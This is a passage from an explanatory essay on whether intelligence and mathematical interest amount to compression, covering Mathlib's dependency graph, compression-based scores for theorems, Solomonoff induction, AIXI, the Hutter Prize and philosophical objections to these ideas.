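The data come from the 17 October 2025 version of Mathlib. Each entry has a signature, which is the statement of a theorem or the type of a definition, and usually a body, which is the proof or the defining expression. A program counted the references in each entry's signature and body to every other entry. These counts form a graph with arrows from each entry to the entries it uses. About 60 pairs of entries refer to each other, and merging each pair leaves 463,661 elements.

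The primitives at the bottom of the graph are the notions built into Lean, such as "and" and the natural numbers, plus a symbol for types. Each primitive has an unwrapped length of 1. The unwrapped length of any other element is the sum of the unwrapped lengths of the elements it refers to, with each counted once per reference.

One example is the lemma that if A and B both hold, then B holds. Its signature refers twice to the symbol for types and once to "and". Its body repeats those three references and adds one to the built-in rule that extracts the second half of an "and". The lemma's unwrapped length is therefore 7, and citing it three times adds 21 to a theorem's unwrapped length. The depth of an element is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to the primitives, and this lemma has depth 1.

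Wrapped length is the number of tokens in the source code. Aksenov and colleagues could have counted references here too, but a single Lean command that automatically searches for a routine proof can leave many references to basic facts in the internal record. Counting tokens keeps this automation from inflating the figures.

The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, which is about one bit per level. The deepest elements are about 300 levels above the primitives. The largest element, a statement in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms, or 345 bits. The median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at every depth, except for some outliers among the deepest elements. Unwrapped length also rises with wrapped length, by about 0.4 bits per token, so elements with five more wrapped tokens tend to be about four times as long when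 unwrapped.

Some very short entries break this last pattern, including one with seven tokens that expands to 10⁴⁸ terms. Such entries include abbreviations, special cases of complicated statements, and final theorems whose proofs rely entirely on the preceding result.

Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement or published a direct reply by early December 2026. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, computed similar quantities for a later version of Mathlib and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between depth and fully expanded size. This confirms that deeper theorems are almost always longer when expanded, but it does not confirm the rate of one bit per level.

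### From the library to the model

Aksenov and colleagues compare these figures with their models of numbers and strings. In one example, the whole numbers have the powers of ten as macros. The shortest way to write 1,000 without using its own macro is as ten hundreds, and 10,000 is likewise ten thousands. Every power of ten therefore has wrapped length 10, while its unwrapped length grows tenfold with each level. This matches two of the findings in Mathlib, where unwrapped length grows exponentially with depth and wrapped length stays flat.

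The model doesn't match the third pattern, because if every macro has the same wrapped length, unwrapped length can't rise with wrapped length. Aksenov and colleagues reply that Mathlib probably also contains the counterparts of ordinary numbers such as 365. Larger ordinary numbers generally take more symbols, so their wrapped and unwrapped lengths rise together. But their wrapped length also rises with depth, which it hardly does in Mathlib. A mixture of macros and ordinary elements could produce all three patterns. Since nobody has estimated the proportions or sorted the entries into the two kinds, the mixture is a way to reconcile the model with the data, not a prediction of the model.

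The sizes also fit only loosely. If the macros are powers of b, each level adds log2 b bits and each macro has wrapped length b. One bit per level therefore implies b = 2 and a wrapped length of 2, but wrapped lengths in Mathlib are 50 or more. A wrapped length of 50 would imply 5.6 bits per level. Most of the tokens in a typical entry are presumably syntax or references to shallow material, and the model has no counterpart for either.

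The comparison with strings matters more, because the conclusion that human mathematics resembles the model in which order is irrelevant depends on it. Aksenov and colleagues argue that in a sparse set of macros for strings, one macro would almost never contain another. Nearly all of them would therefore have depth 1, unlike a library with 300 levels.

This is true of macros scattered at random among the strings, but macros can also be chosen deliberately. For example, we can start with the letters a and b and name the strings ab and ba. Joining these in both orders gives abba and baab, which we also name. Repeating the step gives abbabaab and baababba, and so on. Each level adds only two names. Every macro consists of two macros from the level below, so its wrapped length is 2, while its unwrapped length doubles with each level. Order matters throughout, since the two strings on each level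 differ only in the arrangement of their letters.

A sparse set of macros for strings can also give one bit per level and a flat wrapped length. This is consistent with the theorem that sparse macros do little for strings, because the theorem covers every string up to a given length, while the Mathlib figures cover only things people chose to name.

The graph could not have revealed the difference between the models, because it records how often an entry uses each other entry but not in what order. Two proofs that apply the same lemmas equally often in different ways therefore look identical. The commutative model consists of exactly such unordered counts. Separating the models would require knowing how many different statements of a given unwrapped length belong to human mathematics, or how well Mathlib's names shorten statements that are not yet in Mathlib.

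Layering alone would not produce the same growth. If each entry cited the previous one once and added ten symbols, 300 levels would give an unwrapped length of about 3,000, not 10¹⁰⁴. The doubling shows that entries reuse earlier material heavily, but heavy reuse is enough to produce it even when the theorems are worthless. The previous section's series that starts with "A and A" doubles in unwrapped length at every level while its wrapped length stays the same, so a library of such theorems would match Mathlib on both measures. A large library of computer programs might too.

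Aksenov and colleagues measured neither kind of library, so they have data on only one side of the comparison in their claim. The data are still some evidence for it, because the claim would have been in doubt if Mathlib had been shallow or if its entries had grown steadily longer with depth.

It is also unclear which parts of Mathlib are responsible for the compression. Aksenov and colleagues treat every element above the primitives as a macro for convenience, but say they don't take this seriously, because so many elements merely restate deeper ones. Others are clearly useful, such as the concept of a filter, which lets one set of theorems cover many kinds of limit. When they kept only definition-like elements as macros, they found little compression. This counts against the view that definitions are mostly responsible, and suggests that much of the compression comes from lemmas and theorems.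 As alternatives, they mention discarding elements that few others cite, or fixing the number of macros and searching for the set that makes the whole library shortest. They call identifying the right set a deep open problem.

Some of the structure in the figures comes from Lean. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed a February 2026 version with 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million references, and found that the compiler had inserted 74.2% of the references. When someone writes a + 0 = a, Lean automatically adds references to its definitions of addition and of numerals. Their graph, extracted with different tools, is 84 levels deep rather than 300. If the largest expansion were the same, 84 levels would give about four bits per level, so the rate of one bit per level can't be treated as a property of mathematics independent of the method. Li and colleagues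 leave open whether the shape of the network is inherent in mathematics or comes from the way people now produce it.

Mathlib's authors don't always make their proofs as short as possible. Aryal expanded every lemma inside individual proofs and searched the results for repeated parts. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the saving possible from naming those parts, and human-written research code achieves 61%. One proof, that a certain matrix has determinant 1, expands to 561,653 nodes, and the way its author organized it saves none of them. The method detects only exact repetition, so it misses the more typical kind of lemma, which authors apply to different cases.

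### Two ratios

If human mathematics is the compressible part of formal mathematics, then compressibility might help to pick out what is worth knowing. Aksenov and colleagues propose two scores, which they hope will give AI systems that explore mathematics a sense of direction. Write S for the statement of an element and B for its body, U for unwrapped length and W for wrapped length. Reductive compression is

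T₀ = (U(S) + U(B)) / (W(S) + W(B)),

which is high when the existing definitions and lemmas greatly shorten the element as a whole. Deductive compression is

I₀ = W(B) / W(S),

which is high when a short statement needs a long proof even with every available name in use. An element with no body has I₀ = 0. They also mention the ratio U(B)/U(S), which would strongly favour theorems like Fermat's Last Theorem, whose elementary statement needs an elaborate theory to prove it.

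An invented library has four elements, and every reference in it counts as one token. D is a definition with five primitives in its type and five in its body. L is a lemma whose statement uses D twice and whose proof uses D four times. T is a theorem whose statement uses D twice and whose proof cites L six times. K is a curiosity that uses none of the other three. Its statement is two primitives long, and its proof, which checks cases, is 98 primitives long.

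| Element | W(S) | W(B) | Unwrapped total | T₀ | I₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 2 | 4 | 60 | 10 | 2 |
| T | 2 | 6 | 380 | 47.5 | 3 |
| K | 2 | 98 | 100 | 1 | 49 |

The scores rank interest differently. T comes first for reductive compression because its eight tokens stand for 380 primitives, while K comes first for deductive compression because nobody has found a shorter proof of it.

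There are real theorems like K, and their scores have no upper limit. The paper's example, credited to Sam Buss, is the statement from the previous section that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. When k is enormous, so is the statement's shortest proof within the system, but the statement itself can still be very short. The example sets k to a value of the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a halting Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with n states can run. This function grows faster than any function that a program can compute.

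For large n, a system can't prove such a statement about itself, since that would amount to proving its own consistency, but a tower of exponentials works just as well. Deductive compression then becomes enormous. Yet few people would care about any one of these theorems, because they belong to an endless family whose members differ only in k.

### A random walk through the library

The proposed remedy is to also count an element's usefulness to others. It adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. A hypothetical walker moves around the graph of references. At each step, it follows one of the current element's references at random with probability α, and otherwise jumps to some other element. Elements that the walker visits often in the long run rank highly.

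A walker that only followed references would end up at the primitives, which is why it needs the jumps. Aksenov and colleagues make the jumps favour compression. They scale the two ratios to comparable sizes and combine them as J₀ = βT₀ + (1 − β)I₀, with β between 0 and 1. The probability of moving from u to v is then

α · r(u,v)/r(u) + (1 − α) · J₀(v)/Z,

where r(u,v) is the number of times u refers to v, r(u) is the total number of references in u, and Z is the sum of J₀ over all elements. The final score of an element is the share of time that the walker spends there.

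In the four-element library, for example, suppose α is 0.85 and the walker jumps whenever it reaches a primitive, where there is nothing to follow. The table gives the share of time the walker spends at each element for three ways of choosing where to jump. It spends the remaining time at the primitives.

| Jumps go to | D | L | T | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four elements equally | 28.0% | 17.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
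| elements in proportion to I₀ | 4.6% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 45.9% |
| elements in proportion to J₀, both ratios scaled to a maximum of 1, β = ½ | 18.1% | 15.9% | 18.2% | 17.5% |

With equal jumps, the definition and lemma that support the rest rank highest, although neither has a high ratio. K gains nothing from its long proof. When jumps follow deductive compression alone, the walker spends almost half its time on K, even though nothing refers to K. Combining the ratios lowers K only to the level of the best theorem.

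So the refinement alone doesn't remove the counterexample. It raises the scores of elements that others use, but most jumps still land on an unused element with a huge ratio. Scaling by the maximum limits the effect of a consistency statement, but makes every other theorem's deductive compression negligible by comparison. Taking logarithms first might work better. Aksenov and colleagues expect that α will need tuning so that the walker doesn't spend all its time at the axioms or at the elements with the largest J₀.

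Li and colleagues found that the second most cited declaration in Mathlib, with 69,580 citations, is that everything equals itself, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem is not in the top 100. They conclude that centrality in the network measures technical utility rather than mathematical depth, which is a further problem for a ranking based on references. The proposed scheme counts this declaration as a primitive, so a ranking could leave it out. But the walker would still visit much of the other machinery that Lean needs for technical reasons, because it lies above the primitives.

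### Results that shorten other results

The two ratios measure how much earlier work shortens a given theorem. One can also measure how much the theorem shortens later work. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that an AI system could rank its own theorems in this way, by how much each compresses the network of proofs.

The essayist Gwern Branwen uses the same idea to explain mathematical taste. *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* compares mathematics with speedrunning, in which players finish video games as fast as possible under increasingly strange restrictions. Both involve enormous effort on apparently arbitrary puzzles, but only mathematics keeps turning out to be useful elsewhere. Branwen argues that this is because a speedrunning trick depends on accidents of one game's code and rarely helps with another, whereas mathematicians study patterns simple enough to recur.

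Branwen recognises that simplicity alone doesn't make mathematics interesting, since there are countless short sums that nobody bothers to write down. A better comparison is a programming language's standard library, which is good if it makes programs in general shorter, and the effort of writing it is spread over all its uses. Branwen argues that mathematicians likewise earn citations, students and prestige for results that shorten other proofs, rather than for short proofs, and calls this reward "the second derivative of compression".

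When a result is new, nobody can know what it will later shorten. Branwen answers that mathematicians rely on taste, which is a set of inherited rules of thumb. Those who choose fruitful topics attract more successors who imitate them than those who choose badly. After many generations, people find certain theorems beautiful without knowing why that feeling is a good guide. The feedback can arrive centuries late, so it can't have shaped anything very intricate, and Branwen infers that taste must consist of fairly simple, broad principles.

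This deals with the consistency statements, which have short statements and long proofs but help to prove hardly anything else. It also explains how mathematicians could favour compression without thinking about it. As an account of history, though, it is a conjecture supported by analogies, and it is easy to adjust. If a valued theorem has shortened nothing so far, a defender can say that it will prove useful later, or that mathematicians were wrong to value it.

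### What mathematicians single out

In March 2026, Aksenov and colleagues wrote that a systematic comparison of their measures with human judgements "remains to be done". In November, Gangloff published something close to it. Gangloff looked at which of 237,115 hand-written theorems in Mathlib people had already singled out, rather than asking mathematicians for ratings. Contributors list 3,205 theorems as the main results of a file. Curators link some theorems from lists of important mathematics, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems. In the documentation, 1,684 theorems have a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. The three selections overlap very little.

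The test pairs a theorem that people singled out with one from the same subfield that they did not, and checks which scores higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Depth | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Fully expanded size | 72.3% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
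| Later use, several measures combined | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Fifteen features of the theorem and its proof combined | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |

The first row is nearly the same as deductive compression. Gangloff did not compute reductive compression, but expanded size should be a good substitute. Unwrapped lengths in Mathlib range over hundreds of bits and wrapped lengths over far fewer, so dividing one by the other should seldom change the order much. Both kinds of compression therefore do carry information about what mathematicians value. They are also wrong in roughly three pairs out of ten, and a combination of features clearly beats either. (Depth and expanded size are almost the same measure, so their agreement is not separate evidence.)

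One of Gangloff's features also uses code length in the sense of prediction. It is the average code length per token of a theorem's statement under a general language model. In about 70% of pairs, the theorem from a curated list or with a name of its own has the lower average. The main results of files show no such difference. The models were not given the theorems' names, but famous statements may have appeared often in their training data, so the lower average could be an effect of fame rather than a cause of it.

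The study's measures of later use come closest to Branwen's proposal. They include an ordinary PageRank score, without jumps that favour compression, and an estimate of how much length Mathlib saves by proving a theorem once instead of repeating the proof wherever it is needed. Adding them to the fifteen features improves the results by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This counts against the view that mathematicians value theorems for shortening other proofs, at least proofs in the same library. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Mathlib covers mostly classical material and a theorem's most important uses may be outside it. If taste is an inherited guess about future use, as Branwen thinks, people may also keep following it when the theorems it favours never prove useful.

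Branwen's inference that taste is simple has better support. A single set of weights on the fifteen features has 91% to 99% of the predictive power of separate weights for each of the three selections, and giving each subfield its own weights does not improve the predictions. Proofs score higher when they are long relative to their statements and rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields.

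The way theorems were selected may explain some of this. The main results in a file usually build on a series of lemmas, so they are bound to be deep. Gangloff checked whether a theorem's position in its file explained the findings, and it added at most one percentage point. But people also name and list theorems because of who proved them, or because students need them, and the selections don't record the reasons.

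Compression can rank important theorems low. In the Metamath library set.mm, 1,317 theorems have names that don't come from a person, and most are elementary laws such as the commutative law. Weights from Mathlib rank these theorems below others more often than above them. Elementary laws have short proofs and build on few earlier results, but they are still important.

Gangloff also tested whether the features could distinguish a theorem from similar but duller statements. A language model wrote variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems, such as special cases and weakened versions, and Gangloff kept those that a program could prove. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features ranked the real theorem above all its variants in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for chance. This small advantage did not carry over to kinds of variants left out of the fitting. Compression may indicate which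 region of mathematics is worth exploring, one of the uses Aksenov and colleagues propose for their ratio, but it gives little indication of which statement in that region to keep.

Definitions follow a different pattern. Mathlib's contributors mark 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main definitions. The features available when somebody writes a definition identify these in 60.9% of pairs, and later use does so in 67.7%. Weights that work for theorems are almost useless for definitions, at 52.2%. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. This gives the forward-looking account some support for definitions. But when Gangloff tried to predict which of the definitions that existed in July 2024 would be used most two years later, considering their form did not improve predictions based on their use at that date.

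## The case that general intelligence is compression

The case that general intelligence is compression begins with a formal argument about prediction. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, developed it in the 1960s, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to action in the 2000s. Franz (2015) presents and endorses the argument in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*. He uses Hutter and Shane Legg's definition, which says that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

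To achieve a goal other than by luck, an agent has to predict the results of its actions. Someone who wants to catch a bus has to estimate when it will leave and how long the walk to the stop will take. Everything an agent perceives can be written as one long string of bits, so its predictions are guesses about how that string continues. A good predictor of strings is also a good compressor, as in the biased coin example. An agent that copes with many kinds of environments therefore needs a compressor that works on many kinds of data, and Franz concludes that research on general AI should mainly aim to build one.

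### A mixture of all programs

A predictor made for biased coins is useless for the digits of π, so it isn't obvious what a predictor for everything would look like. Solomonoff's answer was to use every program at once and give the shorter ones more weight. The probability of a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where each program counts once, without any superfluous bits at its end. As *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, this is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when coin flips supply the program. The probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), where xb is x followed by b. The formula follows two old maxims: Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation, and a principle of Epicurus, which keeps every explanation that fits.

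Suppose only two programs matter. The first begins with a three-bit instruction to copy whatever follows, so it takes 3 + n bits to print n digits. The second is ten bits long and prints 010101 endlessly. The digits that arrive alternate in this way.

| Digits seen | Copying program | Alternating program | Probability that the next digit alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 10 bits | 50.4% |
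| 4 | 7 bits | 10 bits | 55.6% |
| 7 | 10 bits | 10 bits | 75.0% |
| 10 | 13 bits | 10 bits | 94.4% |
| 14 | 17 bits | 10 bits | 99.6% |

At first the copying program is shorter, and the mixture gives alternation little weight. After seven digits the programs are equally long, and from then on each new digit doubles the odds in favour of alternation. If the fifteenth digit broke the pattern, the alternating program would be eliminated. Programs such as "alternate for 14 digits, then do something else" would then gain weight in the full sum, but they start with less because they need extra bits to specify where the break comes.

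However long the alternation lasts, the alternating program contributes 2^−10 to the sum. The mixture therefore never needs more than ten bits to encode the whole string. The general result has the same proof. Mathematicians can also write M as a weighted sum of predictors. If a predictor μ has weight w in the mixture, then M(x) is at least w·μ(x), and so

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 μ(x) − log2 w.

This property is called dominance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that the bound holds for every finite string, with no assumption about where the data come from. If w is 2^(−K(μ)), the mixture's code is at most K(μ) bits longer than μ's. So if μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, its code can be at most 1,000 bits shorter than the mixture's, which over a million digits is a thousandth of a bit per digit.

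A second theorem does require an assumption, that a computable random process generates the data. The mixture's probabilities then converge to the true ones with probability 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when a program generates a string exactly, the number of wrong guesses is at most a fixed multiple of the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

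No computer can run such a predictor. Sterkenburg gives a short proof adapted from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a string by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and adding a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A program slightly longer than the predictor's own can print this string, but the predictor needs at least one bit to encode each digit, so it doesn't compress the string at all. Every compressor that anyone can build therefore fails completely on some highly regular data.

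### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that combines universal prediction with a rule for choosing actions. In each cycle it acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A possible environment ν is a program that gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for any sequence of actions. AIXI starts by giving each environment a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), then shifts weight towards those that predict its experience well. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less.

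In a simple example, AIXI chooses between two levers, and only two environments are possible. In the first, which takes 10 bits to describe, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the second, which takes 13 bits, the rewards are swapped. Because its description is 3 bits shorter, the first environment starts with 2³, or 8, times the weight of the second. The expected reward is therefore 8/9 for the left lever and 1/9 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left one. A reward of 0 would rule out the first environment, and AIXI would switch to the right lever.

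Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same weights. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν) over all environments ν.

Success in an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as success in one with a 20-bit description. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises the sum of these weighted successes.

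Franz regards AIXI as a mathematical solution to general AI, and compression as "the core part" that researchers still have to make practical. Hutter and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker without game-specific programming. It replaced the sum over all programs with a predictor for patterns that depend on a limited stretch of the recent past, and Franz doubts that the method can go much further.

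The measure doesn't require an agent to compress anything. Leike and Hutter note that a policy can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first k actions in a table, if k is large enough that later rewards hardly matter. But even with two possible percepts per step, a table for 100 steps would need about 10³⁰ entries, and someone would have to work them out. So compression can be necessary only for agents with limited memory, which includes all real ones.

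### Curiosity as compression progress

AIXI takes its rewards as given. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed that an agent should also reward itself for learning to compress. If h is everything the agent has experienced so far, the reward for an update to its compressor is

code length of h with the old compressor − code length of h with the new one.

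Suppose an agent can watch one of three screens, each showing 1,000 binary digits. The first shows only zeros, the second shows flips of a fair coin, and the third shows flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The agent already knows about rows of zeros, so it needs almost no bits to encode the first screen and can't improve on that. It needs 1,000 bits for the second, whatever it learns. It also needs 1,000 bits for the third at first, but only about 469 once it knows the bias, so learning the bias earns it a reward of about 531 bits. After that, the agent has nothing more to gain and looks for something else.

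Schmidhuber derives both curiosity and boredom from this rule. An agent rewarded for progress seeks out regularities that it can learn but has not yet learned. If it were rewarded for short codes instead, it would watch the zeros for ever, and if it were rewarded for surprise, it would never leave the fair coin. Both compressors have to encode the same history, or the agent could earn rewards just by switching to easier data. Schmidhuber extends the idea to science, art and humour. On his account, an observer finds things beautiful when they have a short code, and interesting while that code is getting shorter.

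Schmidhuber's theory rewards an agent for progress in compression. This makes compression a goal as well as a means, so the theory comes closer than AIXI to equating intelligence with compression. But Schmidhuber adds this reward to ordinary external rewards, since a curious agent may still have other needs, such as food. The agent also needs a separate procedure to work out which actions are likely to bring progress.

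### Compressing what people write

Sutskever applies the same reasoning to ordinary text, without an ideal predictor. Queloz and Beckmann quote his description of language as a "projection of the world onto text". What people write depends on what they know, want and have seen. A model can make a text's code much shorter by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. Part of the remaining length depends on the facts behind the text, and a model can remove that part only by representing those facts in some form.

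In Sutskever's detective story, a reader with no idea which of ten suspects is guilty needs log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, to encode the name, while a reader who has solved the crime needs almost none. But a novel of 500,000 characters would take about 440,000 bits at the rate of the best compressor in the Hutter Prize, so solving the crime shortens the compressed text by less than 0.001%. Understanding the characters presumably helps on many other pages too. Even so, a compressor could improve a great deal by handling spelling better without getting any better at identifying the culprit.

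The Hutter Prize, which has run since 2006, is a contest to compress text from Wikipedia. Its *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives the rationale that intelligence is "a slippery concept" while "file sizes are hard numbers". Compressing data requires finding regularities in it, and Wikipedia covers much of what people know, so the ideal compressor for it would have to be very clever.

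Hutter Prize entrants must compress a file containing the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia download so that it can be reproduced exactly. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the programs that compress and decompress it. Each program must run without a graphics processor, using at most 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours on one of the test machines. An entry must shorten the record by at least 1% to win, and the prize is €500,000 multiplied by the percentage improvement. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record of 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character, in September 2024, and it still stood in April 2026.

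The size of the programs counts toward an entry's total, so an entrant would gain nothing by hiding Wikipedia inside the unpacking program. Every byte of a model also adds to that total. One newer submission, *cmix-obias*, includes a small neural network whose trained weights take up only 23,002 bytes.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that counting the model's size has made the contest irrelevant to modern AI, which improves mainly through scale. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text reduces the total size only after about 800 terabytes of text, and the contest supplies one gigabyte. It suggests asking programs to predict future edits to Wikipedia instead. Nobody can copy those edits into a model in advance, so the model's size would no longer have to count.

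Another way round the problem is to let the model learn while it compresses. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed the same file to 105,388,353 bytes with a neural network of 163 million parameters as the only predictor. At one byte each, the parameters alone would take up more space than that. But the unpacking program repeats the same training as it decodes, as Bob does in prequential coding, so the message contains a 4.33-megabyte starting point for the network instead of the trained parameters. The result is on a related benchmark with looser limits. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, reports that packing or unpacking the file takes two high-end graphics processors about a week. A dozen compressors that combine neural networks with other methods make the file even smaller.

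A program's success at compressing one known file is weak evidence of general intelligence. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the programs are learning syntax, semantics or just formatting, and suspects that recent ones are tuned too closely to the test file. The rules explicitly allow such tuning, even if a program fails on every other file.

### The planner

One objection to the formal argument is that AIXI has a planner as well as a compressor. The planner compares courses of action and picks the best. A second agent in the room with the levers could have the same compressor as AIXI but always pull the lever it expects to give less reward. Both agents would encode the same history in the same number of bits, yet Leike and Hutter note that an agent that minimises its expected reward gets the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score. A defender could reply that the second agent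 is just as intelligent as AIXI but has the opposite goal. That reply doesn't work for a third agent, which has the same compressor but ignores it and pulls levers at random.

Planning can also be the hard part. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a player who knows them can tell exactly what position any move will produce. The player has hardly anything left to compress about how the pieces move, but still doesn't know which move to make.

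Defenders can reply that compression only has to account for the agent's model of the world. AIXI's planner is the same short procedure in every environment. It calculates the expected reward of every possible plan and takes the best. Everything AIXI learns about its world is in the predictor. This is a good reply for an agent with unlimited computing time, but real agents can't evaluate every plan, and a large part of skill at chess is knowing which few to consider.

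Sutskever's argument suggests a bolder reply, that compressing the right data might produce a planner as well as a world model. Records of chess games contain the results of planning, so a system that predicted a grandmaster's moves well enough might have to do something like planning itself. It would still only predict the moves, and somebody would have to set it up to play them.

This objection refutes the identity reading, because agents with the same compressor can differ enormously in how well they act. The sufficiency reading holds only if it is qualified. Enough compression gives an agent a world model, but to act intelligently the agent also needs a goal and, unless the data were rich enough to teach planning, a way to plan. The objection does not affect the necessity reading.

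### When the machine is badly chosen

Another objection is that the weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the choice of universal machine. For compression, the invariance theorem limits the effect of this choice to a constant number of bits. Leike and Hutter prove that no such theorem is possible for AIXI's behaviour.

The main construction starts with any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever", and a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it enters "hell", where it never receives any reward again. One can then construct a universal machine on which this world has a very short program. The agent therefore starts with odds of 1 to ε that the threat is real, where ε is a small number that can be chosen freely.

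With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. The most it can expect from deviating is about 0.0099, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. The right lever might give a reward of 1 every time, but the agent never finds out. An agent that follows the policy has the same experiences in the world with hell as in the normal one, so no amount of experience makes it less sure that deviating leads to hell.

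This machine need not be very unusual by the standard of the invariance theorem. It needs seven extra bits to run any program written for the normal machine, and if the policy is simple, the translation in the other direction is also short. The agent also predicts well. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem that AIXI's expectations about the results of its own policy converge to the truth. An agent can therefore compress its own experience very well and still act foolishly, because it never sees the results of the actions it doesn't take.

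Leike and Hutter similarly conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because scores on the measure of intelligence depend on the choice of universal machine. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine, and an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of machine matters only when data are scarce, because predictions become independent of it as a string grows longer. It adds that one could put all existing scientific knowledge in front of any new data, so that no string is ever short. But Sterkenburg points out that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are strings on which their predictions never converge. Also, a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, but an agent that never tries the right action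 gets no data about it, however long it runs.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that this reply also conflicts with a common answer to the complaint that nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, which is that people can use computable approximations. Different approximations do not always converge, so anyone who relies on them can no longer argue that convergence makes the choice of machine harmless.

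A better remedy for agents is to make them explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter agree that exploration helps, but warn that one method with a proven guarantee requires the agent to take actions it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Exploration also adds another component to the agent that isn't a compressor.

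Theorists have also looked for a universal machine natural enough for everyone to accept. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by the length of the programs they need to simulate one another, and found that this method gives no answer. Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective choice. He eventually came to see the machine as a way to express what one already knows, according to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016).

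### Whether brevity leads to truth

Hutter writes in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) that science is the application of Occam's razor. Solomonoff's theory seems to justify the razor with a proof that his predictors, which favour strings with short programs, converge on the truth whenever a computable process generates the data. The proof appears to show that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

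In a 2016 paper, Sterkenburg argues that this inference fails. The argument relies on a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter that two methods produce exactly the same set of predictors. The first applies Solomonoff's formula with every possible universal machine. The second averages the predictions of the same broad class of hypotheses, using any positive weights that a program can approximate from below, whether or not they seem to favour simple hypotheses. Any such average converges on the truth if the true hypothesis is in the class, since every hypothesis there has some weight. The predictors are therefore reliable because they leave out no computable hypothesis, and it is unclear what simplicity adds.

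In the example with two programs, if the alternating program had a weight of 2^−50 instead of 2^−10, the mixture would still learn the pattern, but only after 40 more digits.

A defender can answer that 40 digits matter to an agent with limited time, and that shorter programs should get more initial weight. But giving some hypotheses more weight leaves less for others, and a different machine would distribute the weight differently. The theory does not determine which distribution will save time in the actual world.

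Many defenders therefore present Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that practical methods should approximate as closely as they can. Sterkenburg replies in the 2026 paper that this advice rules out no method that a computer can run, because each one counts as an approximation of the ideal on some choice of universal machine. Every approximation also loses the ability to work on all computable data, which is what made the ideal attractive.

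Sterkenburg applies the point to a 2025 study of neural networks by Chris Mingard and colleagues. They found that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly, and suggested that this may help explain why trained networks work well on new examples. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, but only as evidence about one particular bias that suits some data and not others. If that is right, a network that compresses text well does so partly because its built-in assumptions fit text, and Solomonoff's theorems do not explain why they fit.

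## The view that compression is a by-product of understanding

Someone can shorten a text without knowing anything about its subject. Some philosophers therefore deny that understanding and compression are the same thing, though they accept that the two go together. They think people who understand a subject can describe it briefly because they understand it. Their view matters for the intelligence claim, since general intelligence presumably includes the ability to understand new subjects. It comes from an older debate about scientific explanation, in which code lengths played hardly any part.

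### Explanation as unification

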